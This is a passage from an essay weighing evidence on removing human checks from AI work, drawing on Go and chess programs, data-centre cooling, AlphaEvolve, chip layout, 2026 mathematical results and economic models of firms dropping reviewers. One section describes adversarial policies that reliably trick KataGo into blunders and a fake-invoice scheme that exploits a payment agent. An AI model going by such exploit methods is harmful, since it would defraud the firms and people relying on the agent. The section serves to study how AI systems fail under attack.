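The best-known of these results is AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. It is weak evidence about the effect of human knowledge because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When the researchers trained different designs on the same set of games, two changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. A lead of 1,200 points means winning about 999 games in 1,000, so the new design could explain nearly all of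 the 100–0 score. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, nevertheless give most of the credit to the new way of learning.

The match against AlphaGo Master is more informative. Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and type of search as AlphaGo Zero, and ran on the same hardware. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The main difference was that Master first learned from human games and used some human-designed features. Its 89–11 defeat suggests that this human help had come to hold it back, although different amounts of training could explain part of the gap.

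In another test, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer corner sequences that no professional was known to have played. These are better evidence than move 37 that human effort had missed something, because corner sequences recur in game after game and professionals have studied them for centuries. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the top-ranked player Ke Jie, who said after losing to AlphaGo Master that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

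Calculation still mattered a great deal. When AlphaGo Zero played the move its network rated highest, without any search, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. But a lot of calculation alone was not enough in chess, where AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero used specialised chips and did much more arithmetic on each position, so it didn't necessarily calculate less overall. The match conditions may also have held Stockfish back, since it had a fixed minute per move and a small memory.

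The programs also needed an enormous amount of practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, compared with the roughly 98,000 professional games going back to 1950 that Shin and colleagues studied. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 chips were generating practice games during that time, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours. The results therefore show what a system can do with both freedom of method and a huge amount of practice, but not that freedom would help without the practice.

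Human players already knew much of what the programs found. AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the most common human chess openings and played them often. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) also reports finding many human chess concepts in its network, though it was trained without human games. A wider search can confirm that existing practice is good, so a company that pays for one may get that confirmation instead of a saving.

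DeepMind removed people only from the training. A person could still have approved every move AlphaGo Zero played in real matches.

### Teams of people and chess engines

Chess also shows how a human partner's contribution changes as the machine improves. In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. According to Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, a strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat a chess supercomputer playing alone. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to look more deeply at particular positions. At that stage, someone who knew far less about chess than a grandmaster could add a lot by managing the search well.

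People also contributed to the engines themselves. In 2016 Stockfish still judged positions by features that grandmasters had helped to design, such as king safety. AlphaZero didn't use such features either, and Stockfish's developers have since adopted a neural network.

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, gives the clearest sign of how little a human partner can still add. Nearly all games between top players now end in draws. Many experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If they are right, and an engine nearly always draws by itself, even an excellent partner can improve its results only slightly. The draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, because an engine left alone might lose a game that its user would have saved.

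### Can people learn the new ideas?

Chan and colleagues write of solutions more efficient than those "a human could have found", but the new corner sequences show only that people had not found them. If people can learn such ideas and use them well, they may also have been able to discover them.

Shin and colleagues looked for signs of learning in 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program, KataGo, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice. A move that left a player with a 49% chance of winning would score 97 out of 100 if the program's choice would have given them 52%. Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2016 and 2017.

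Professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was only 0.09 points.

Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain this improvement. It remained when Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40% of the total. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, where players face positions they have never seen, and players responded better after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line.

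*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, which can't prove that AI caused the change. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while other professionals did. The article also reports a separate analysis, which found that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years and that younger players gained considerably more.

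A gain of two percentage points a move is a lot over a whole game, but people are still far weaker than the programs. No human has had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A player with that rating would expect to win roughly one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero, which is rated 5,185. People have learned some of the programs' ideas, but they can't calculate well enough to use them as the programs do.

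#### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people directly. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, then narrowed these to the ones that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 2% of the patterns passed both steps.

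Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

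In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In some continuations, that weakness makes it worth giving up the queen. The grandmaster missed the idea but could explain its point after seeing the solution. Another concept involved giving up material for more space. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who found the right move before the lesson on this concept but rejected the right move in a new puzzle afterwards.

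The study had no comparison group, and the puzzles before and after the lesson were different. The grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange-looking answers. The researchers also chose only teachable patterns, which left out most of what AlphaZero might have learned, so the results can't show how much of it people could learn.

The evidence from games suggests that some of the ideas the systems found were within human reach, though people had not found them. If people can understand a better solution, an organisation can let a system search freely once, write the result into an ordinary procedure, and keep its human checks. It has to keep relying on the system only when using the solution takes the same calculation as finding it, as it does in Go at the highest level.

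### Simple tricks that beat strong programs

A program can be far better than people at ordinary play and still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo when it ran at settings that make it better than any human. They did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

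Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's central weakness persisted even in versions trained specifically to resist it. Millions of practice games had not removed it, probably because an opponent trying to play good Go rarely creates the positions that expose it.

This weakness also affects the evidence on human learning, because Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge the quality of human moves. If the program misjudges some kinds of position, their scores will contain the same errors. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the weakness appears mainly in positions an attacker deliberately set up.

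A company can face the same problem when outsiders profit from its agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 ordinary invoices a year and makes a $500 error on 0.1% of them, so the company loses $50,000. A fraudster then finds a type of fake invoice that the agent pays 97% of the time. If the fraudster sends 1,000 of them for $500 each, the company loses another $485,000. It could not have predicted this loss from an error rate measured on honest suppliers. A clerk who recognised the trick could stop most of the payments, just as a Go expert who knew the attack could warn KataGo's operator. But the same expert might also have stopped AlphaGo's move 37, so the value of human approval depends partly on whether anyone is trying to deceive the system.

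### What games have that most work lacks

AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go, so it could compute the board position after any sequence of moves. An accounts department has no equivalent rules for predicting exactly how a supplier will respond to a late payment. Both players in Go can also see the whole board, whereas an agent paying invoices may have no information about a flood at a supplier's warehouse the day before. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method applies most directly to games in which nothing is hidden and one side's gain is the other's loss.

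Games also have a clear score. Even in Go, defining it took some care, because the scoring rules people use don't give a definite result if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries. For training, DeepMind used a version of the rules that a computer can always apply. Most companies can't do the same. They can count the invoices an agent closes, but can't so easily score whether a supplier will still offer them good terms next year.

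An agent can practise quickly in a game, and its mistakes cost no money. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, about 19 a second. A company that handles 100,000 invoices a year would need 49 years to give an agent that many real invoices. It would also have to pay for the agent's mistakes, whereas AlphaGo Zero could start with completely random moves. If only 1% of the invoice payments went wrong, at $500 each, the mistakes would cost $24.5 million.

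The practice doesn't carry over to other tasks either. DeepMind used the same learning method for Go, chess and shogi but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. A company could therefore reuse the method for a new job but would have to pay for the practice again.

Some companies can let a system practise in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, but they have to build one accurate enough that methods that work in it also work with real suppliers, customers or machines. DeepMind didn't have this problem with Go, because a computer can reproduce the game exactly.

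## Checking the evidence from engineering, operations and mathematics

Google's data centres provide a direct test outside games, because operators first carried out an AI system's advice and Google later let the system act by itself. Nobody can simulate a data centre as exactly as a game of Go, but energy use measures success almost as clearly as winning does. The three conditions used to judge the evidence from games also apply here.

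### Cooling data centres

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the version that gave advice. They trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures and pump speeds. Some networks predicted how efficiently the building would run after a change in settings, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out unsafe advice. In a live data centre, following the advice cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Google had been trying to reduce its energy use for ten years, so skilled people had already looked for savings.

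The effect on the whole electricity bill is much smaller. Data centres measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. The system cut the overhead, meaning everything above a PUE of 1, by 15%. If a site's computers draw 10 megawatts and its PUE is 1.12, the overhead is 1.2 megawatts and a 15% cut saves 0.18 megawatts. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $110,000 a year, or 1.6% of the bill.

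Operators told DeepMind that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the replacement, which reads the sensors every five minutes and sends new settings straight to the local control system. A year contains about 105,000 five-minute intervals. If an operator spent a minute on each, at $40 an hour, the work would cost about $70,000 a year, using up nearly two thirds of the $110,000 saving. Removing the operator can therefore make the system much more profitable without saving any more energy.

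The energy figures don't show that removing the operators saved more energy. Direct control improved efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months, both less than the 40% achieved when the system advised operators. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the 40% comes from tests at one site and the 30% is a twelve-month average measured against past performance. Google also kept the new system within narrower limits for safety, which Gamble and Gao acknowledge may reduce the energy savings. When people no longer vet each action, a company may have to forbid some actions that a person would have approved.

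The rise from 12% to 30% more likely came from additional data. The number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million over those nine months. Removing the operators may have helped indirectly, if the system learned from trying settings they wouldn't have chosen. To separate the two effects, Google would have needed to give another system the same data and have operators carry out its advice.

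The system found methods that surprised its operators. In winter, it learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. But operators had already learned some of what the system found from its earlier advice, such as spreading the load over more equipment. After 2018, operators still set the limits and could switch the system off at any time, and the local control system checked every action against its own rules.

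### Trials in commercial buildings

Google compared its system with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better test, run with Trane, a provider of building-management systems. For three months at each of two sites, the AI system and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. One site was a university campus, and the other contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

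The AI system used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller before the trials, so the savings might be larger at an average building. Both systems were automatic, so the trials compared a system that chooses its own method with a good fixed procedure, rather than with a human operator.

Every five minutes, the AI system considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted the energy use of each one. Let μ be their average prediction and σ a measure of how much they disagreed. After discarding combinations likely to break a limit, the system usually chose the one with the lowest

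μ + ασ

where α sets how cautious it was. Now and then it favoured combinations with a low value of μ − ασ instead, which led it to try promising settings it knew little about. One thing it learned was to make the cooling towers work harder in some conditions. The towers then used more power, but they supplied colder water to the chillers, which saved more than the towers used.

These trials support Gwern's argument that acting helps a system learn. The old controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied its settings, so networks trained on its records often ignored the settings and predicted from the other readings. The researchers got more useful data from days when the AI was in control. A company could also get such data by having an operator vary the settings, but at one reading every five minutes, collecting enough would take a long time either way.

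People did a lot of work to make this possible. The researchers worked with Trane and the building managers to define 59 limits on the system's actions and 24 on the conditions those actions produced. The managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but had never had to list them all in advance. If a plant uses $500,000 of electricity a year, savings of 9% to 13% are worth $45,000 to $65,000. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year would have to look after three or four such plants for the savings to cover that cost.

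The annual saving could also be lower than the trials suggest, because they ran between the cooler and warmer seasons, and the system saved less when the weather was hot and the equipment was near full capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve runs the kind of automated search loop described earlier, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) report several uses of it inside Google. The most valuable may be a rule for Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, so any idle processing power is wasted.

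Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to least when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job would take 20% of each resource on one machine, but 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory on another. The first machine scores −2.4 and the second −4.75, so the job goes to the first.

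The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google's engineers then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and measured the effect again after introducing it everywhere. Compared with the earlier rule, the new one recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. If running those machines cost $10 billion a year (a made-up figure), the saving would be worth $70 million a year.

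To produce this gain, the agent needed freedom only during the search. The result is a short formula that engineers can read, which is partly why Google preferred it to a neural network. Novikov and colleagues don't report how hard engineers had tried to improve the old rule, so it is hard to say whether engineers would have found the new one using the same simulator and ordinary optimisation software.

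The other uses inside Google had different baselines:

| Task | Compared with | Gain | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing up a calculation used to train Gemini, Google's AI model | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1% | Engineers let the search change only how the work was divided, so it couldn't alter the result |
| The attention calculation in an AI model | Code that a compiler had already optimised | 32% faster | Experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs |
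| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs) | A highly optimised design | Fewer unnecessary bits | Chip designers checked the change |

The first row is the strongest case, because experts had worked on the same problem. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering. Speeding up the calculation by 23% shortened training by only 1%, so the calculation must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time. For a $100 million training run, 1% is worth $1 million.

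The other two rows are weaker evidence that people couldn't have done as well. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that engineers don't usually edit the kind of code in the second row by hand, so they may not have tried to improve it. For the third row, ordinary chip-design software used later in the process independently found the same improvement.

#### Later uses

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database, it cut the data written to storage for each request by 20%.

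Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve already heavily optimised routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If vans drive that distance at $1.50 a kilometre, the saving is about $22,500 a year. If warehouse workers walk it at 5 kilometres an hour and earn $20 an hour, the saving is about $60,000. The cost of setting up the search could cancel out either saving if it took an expert several months.

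The amount of expert work varies a lot. Google Cloud explains that customers have to supply a starting program, background knowledge and a scoring function. Georgiev and colleagues needed only hours for a typical mathematical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what to specify only by looking at early results. A company may therefore still need people between searches, even if it removes them from the search itself.

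### The dispute over chip layout

Google's own systems were the baseline in the AlphaEvolve cases, but researchers have disagreed for years about the right baseline for another Google result, a system for arranging the parts of a chip. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained the system to place large components such as memory blocks, and commercial software then placed the many smaller ones. They scored layouts higher for short wires and lower for crowding. They reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months.

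Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tried to reproduce Google's method on chip designs that other researchers could also use. They found that simulated annealing, a standard search method from the 1980s, often did better. It makes random changes to a layout and accepts some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. If simulated annealing does as well as Google's system, ordinary optimisation software can produce the gain over human designers without a learning system.

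Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the test was unfair. They said Cheng and colleagues hadn't first trained the system on other chips, which was central to the method, and had used much less computing power and stopped training too early. Google has used the system's layouts in several generations of TPUs, which is good evidence that they are useful. But outsiders can't check whether a well-tuned conventional program would have produced equally good layouts, because Google's designs are confidential.

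The dispute matters less when judging how much labour is saved. A layout that only matches the experts' is still valuable if it takes six hours instead of months, but conventional software would provide that saving too.

### Multiplying matrices

Computers often multiply matrices, and the best-known claim about AlphaEvolve concerns a way to do it in fewer steps. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 numbers in the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4 × 4 matrices if each is divided into four 2 × 2 blocks. Applying it first to the blocks and then to the numbers within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

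AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built specifically for this problem, reduced the number to 47 in 2022, but only for a special arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, it reduced the number for 5 × 5 matrices from the human record of 98 to 96. Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) improved on this with a method that needs 95.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method for this setting. Critics pointed to earlier methods that used 48 or fewer.

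One of these came from Shmuel Winograd in 1968. To multiply a row x by a column y, a computer has to work out x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄. Winograd rewrote this as

(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) + (x₃ + y₄)(x₄ + y₃) − x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ − y₁y₂ − y₃y₄

The last four products each involve only the row or only the column, so the computer can calculate them once and reuse them. That takes two multiplications for each of the 16 answers, two for each of the four rows and two for each of the four columns, or 48 in all. But the formula works only if y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is true of numbers but generally false for matrices, so the method can't be repeated with blocks in place of the numbers. Repetition makes a small saving grow on large matrices, so Novikov and colleagues exclude methods like Winograd's that can't be repeated this way.

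The stronger objection is that Igor Kaporin published a 48-multiplication method in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve was announced. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) acknowledges the method as a similar earlier result, although *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) still credits AlphaEvolve with being first.

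The two methods are different, and AlphaEvolve's has turned out to be more useful. Dumas and colleagues converted AlphaEvolve's method into a version that needs no complex numbers, which are slower to compute with. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) then proved in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that Kaporin's method has no equivalent version using only real numbers. AlphaEvolve also improved the best-known results for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes, so its record doesn't depend on the 4 × 4 case.

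Methods that use fewer multiplications aren't always faster, because they need extra additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the number of operations other than multiplication to 204. For large matrices with n rows, the method takes about 7.4 × n^2.792 operations, compared with about 6 × n^2.807 for a standard version of Strassen's. By these formulas, the new method needs fewer operations only when a matrix has more than about a million rows. The best refinements of the two methods lower the constants to about 5.7 and 5 respectively, and the break-even point to about 4,500 rows. These estimates ignore smaller terms and the time a computer spends moving data, so it is too early to put a money value on the result.

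### Three results from 2026

AI systems have since solved much harder problems, with people doing less of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that researchers had relied on for about 25 years. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition has the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n letters, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. Known algorithms were much faster than trying them all, but if the hypothesis were true, the hardest cases would always take at least 2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ above zero.

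The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning its exponent grows more slowly than n, so on large enough problems it takes fewer steps than any algorithm whose exponent is a fixed fraction of n. Those problems may be larger than any that people need to solve, so the result has no clear financial value yet. It does remove the support for many proofs that other problems are hard. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

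Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. This is far better evidence than move 37 that a system can find something experts had missed, because researchers had spent decades looking for faster 3-SAT algorithms and a computer could check the answer.

The attack on HAWK has clearer practical value. HAWK was a candidate for a US digital signature standard, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the steps an attacker needs from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers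 withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage, which would pay for about 21 weeks of an expert's time at $120 an hour. That is a good price for finding a weakness that two years of review had missed, especially since nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so nobody would have to replace it. But the figure doesn't include any failed attempts. If a company spent $100,000 on each of ten such schemes and broke only one, that success would cost $1 million.

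The Navier–Stokes result used far more AI labour. These equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds, a problem that carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours.

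If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. The MirrorCode run described earlier cost about $18 an hour. At that price, the search would cost about $16 million, more than the prize alone would justify, although OpenAI's actual cost could be very different from what a customer would pay. Checking each agent's work for one minute an hour would add nearly 15,000 hours of human labour, more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A search this large can be this quick only if most of it runs without human intervention.

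### Would people have found these anyway?

For a company, the useful question is how much later people would have found the same solution. Suppose a solution is worth b a year, the AI search costs K more than the human one would have, and people would have needed D more years. The gain from using AI is then roughly

b × D − K

In the earlier example, Google's scheduling rule was worth $70 million a year. If engineers would have found it six months later without AlphaEvolve, AlphaEvolve's contribution was worth $35 million before costs. If they had only a 10% chance of finding it in any year, they would have taken ten years on average, and the contribution would be worth $700 million, ignoring interest. So the value of a discovery can depend more on D, the time people would have taken to find it themselves, than on the size of the improvement, and D is usually a guess.

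On more than 50 mathematical problems, the first AlphaEvolve system matched the best-known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. So in most cases, people had already found a solution at least as good. Many of those solutions may be the best possible, so this doesn't show that people are better at searching. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) describes a problem on which earlier human work beat AlphaEvolve, though the researchers had let it run for at most two minutes, in a slow programming language.

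The simpler proofs that followed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show that researchers could understand and improve on the idea once they had seen it. They are much weaker evidence that researchers would have found it themselves. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, and they knew where to look once they learned it was false. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the result at almost the same time, which suggests that neither company's search brought it forward by much, given that its rival was also searching.

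People may have been much closer to solving Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

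On November 20, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite even without an outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (Tao, 2026) describes the proof. D may have been short whether Buckmaster or OpenAI is right about the method. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents mainly completed an approach that people had chosen. If OpenAI is right, its agents found the approach independently, but a small team was still only months from a stronger result.

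Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof was also heavily AI-assisted, so it doesn't show that mathematicians would have managed without AI. The dispute is better evidence about the effect of removing people from the search than about the effect of using AI. A company that already gives its experts good AI tools should compare a team of agents with those experts using their tools, and the difference may be a few weeks or months.

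Biologists have had a similar argument about an enzyme system. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The new system's function was still unknown in early October, so nobody could judge its value.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its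 biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If the two findings are the same, people had already made the discovery, and D was zero for anyone with access to the Copenhagen work. Anthropic's search could still have been independent, and 21 hours is very fast. Mestre's suggestion about human guidance raises a separate problem, because if a biologist told the agents which enzyme families to examine, that advice may have contributed more than thousands of hours of searching. To find out whether it can do without such a person, a company would have to repeat the search without the advice.

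## Adding competition, taxes, liability and costs to others

The savings and discoveries counted so far are for a single organisation whose prices, customers and rules stay the same as it removes people. In practice, rivals can copy it, governments tax wages and machines differently, and some of its agents' mistakes hurt people outside the organisation. An organisation can therefore gain from removing a person while everybody else loses more than it gains. Conversely, the law can make an organisation pay for a check that catches nothing.

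### Two firms that both drop their checks

Suppose two travel sites let AI agents book trips. Each makes a profit of $500,000 a year after spending $100,000 on reviewers, who catch bookings for the wrong date or city. If one site drops its reviewers, it saves $100,000, but its mistakes put some people off booking through agents, which costs the two sites a total of $160,000 in lost business. Travellers don't remember which site made the mistake, so each site loses $80,000.

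| | B keeps reviewers | B drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps reviewers | A $500,000, B $500,000 | A $420,000, B $520,000 |
| A drops reviewers | A $520,000, B $420,000 | A $440,000, B $440,000 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A makes $20,000 more by dropping its reviewers, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop them, and each ends up with $60,000 less than if both had kept them.

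The result holds only if the $100,000 saving is more than one site's share of the lost business but less than the total. If a site's decision to drop its reviewers cost the market only $90,000, both sites would gain by dropping them. If travellers knew which site to blame, a site that dropped its reviewers would lose the full $160,000, so both would keep them. The example also assumes that the sites can't make a binding agreement and that they choose only once. If they faced the same choice every year, each might keep its reviewers for as long as the other did, but this would be hard to sustain because neither can see whether the other's reviewers actually read what they approve.

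A site has more reason to drop its reviewers when more sites share the resulting loss. With ten sites, each would lose only $16,000 by dropping its own reviewers, so even a small saving would make that worthwhile. A site with no rivals would bear the whole loss, so it would keep its reviewers.

Lower profits don't always mean waste, though. Suppose the reviewers never caught anything and competition forces both sites to pass the whole saving on to travellers. Profits then stay at $500,000 and travellers pay $200,000 less. A site that moved first would have made extra money, as Chan and colleagues expect of organisations that deploy more agentic systems than their competitors, but only until its rival did the same.

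### Models in which firms automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a similar trap, in which laid-off workers spend less. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the lost sales are spread across every firm in the market.

Let s be the saving per task, ℓ the spending that the market loses per task, and N the number of firms. Tasks get harder to automate as a firm goes on, at a rate k. Each firm then automates a share of its tasks equal to

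(s − ℓ/N) / k

while the share that would give all the firms the most profit is

(s − ℓ) / k

Suppose, using values from one of the paper's illustrations, that a task costs $1 with a person and 30 cents with AI, so s is 70 cents. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost wages and would have spent half of the rest in this market, so ℓ is 35 cents. With seven firms and k equal to $1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. Averaged over all of a firm's tasks, profit is 1.6 cents a task higher than if no firm had automated, but it could have been 6.1 cents higher, so competition removes nearly three quarters of the possible gain.

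Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on rivals, which would be 30 cents in this example. In their model, a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the amount of automation, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. They add that if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative and firms would automate too little.

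This model is about layoffs, unlike the travel example, which is about mistakes. It applies only if a company dismisses its approvers rather than moving them to other work. The fall in demand must also be large enough for other firms to notice, and dismissing a few thousand approvers across a country wouldn't reduce demand that much.

The main objection is that income doesn't disappear when it moves from workers to owners. The economist Brian Albrecht made this case shortly before the paper appeared, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a reply to a widely read Citrini Research scenario about AI causing an economic crisis. He argues that owners either spend their extra income or save it, and that savings pay for investment, such as data centres. Falling prices also leave customers with money for other things. In his example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to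 run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their mechanism may vanish in an economy that adjusts without friction, but argue that owners buy few extra mass-market goods and that producers can't quickly switch to selling what owners do want. They add that lower interest rates would normally turn the extra saving into investment, but rates can't fall far if they are already near zero, and borrowing can't make up for a permanent loss of income. The argument about owners and producers is plausible for a few years in a hard-hit industry, but less convincing for a whole economy over decades. US interest rates were also well above zero when the paper came out.

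#### When automation depends on what others do

In Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, firms are not bound to automate whatever their rivals do. A law practice or design studio can keep a team of specialists who work with AI, or let AI do most of the team's work and pay for it by usage. The team earns more on each dollar of sales, but the firm has to pay its salaries even when business is slow. Keeping the team is worthwhile if

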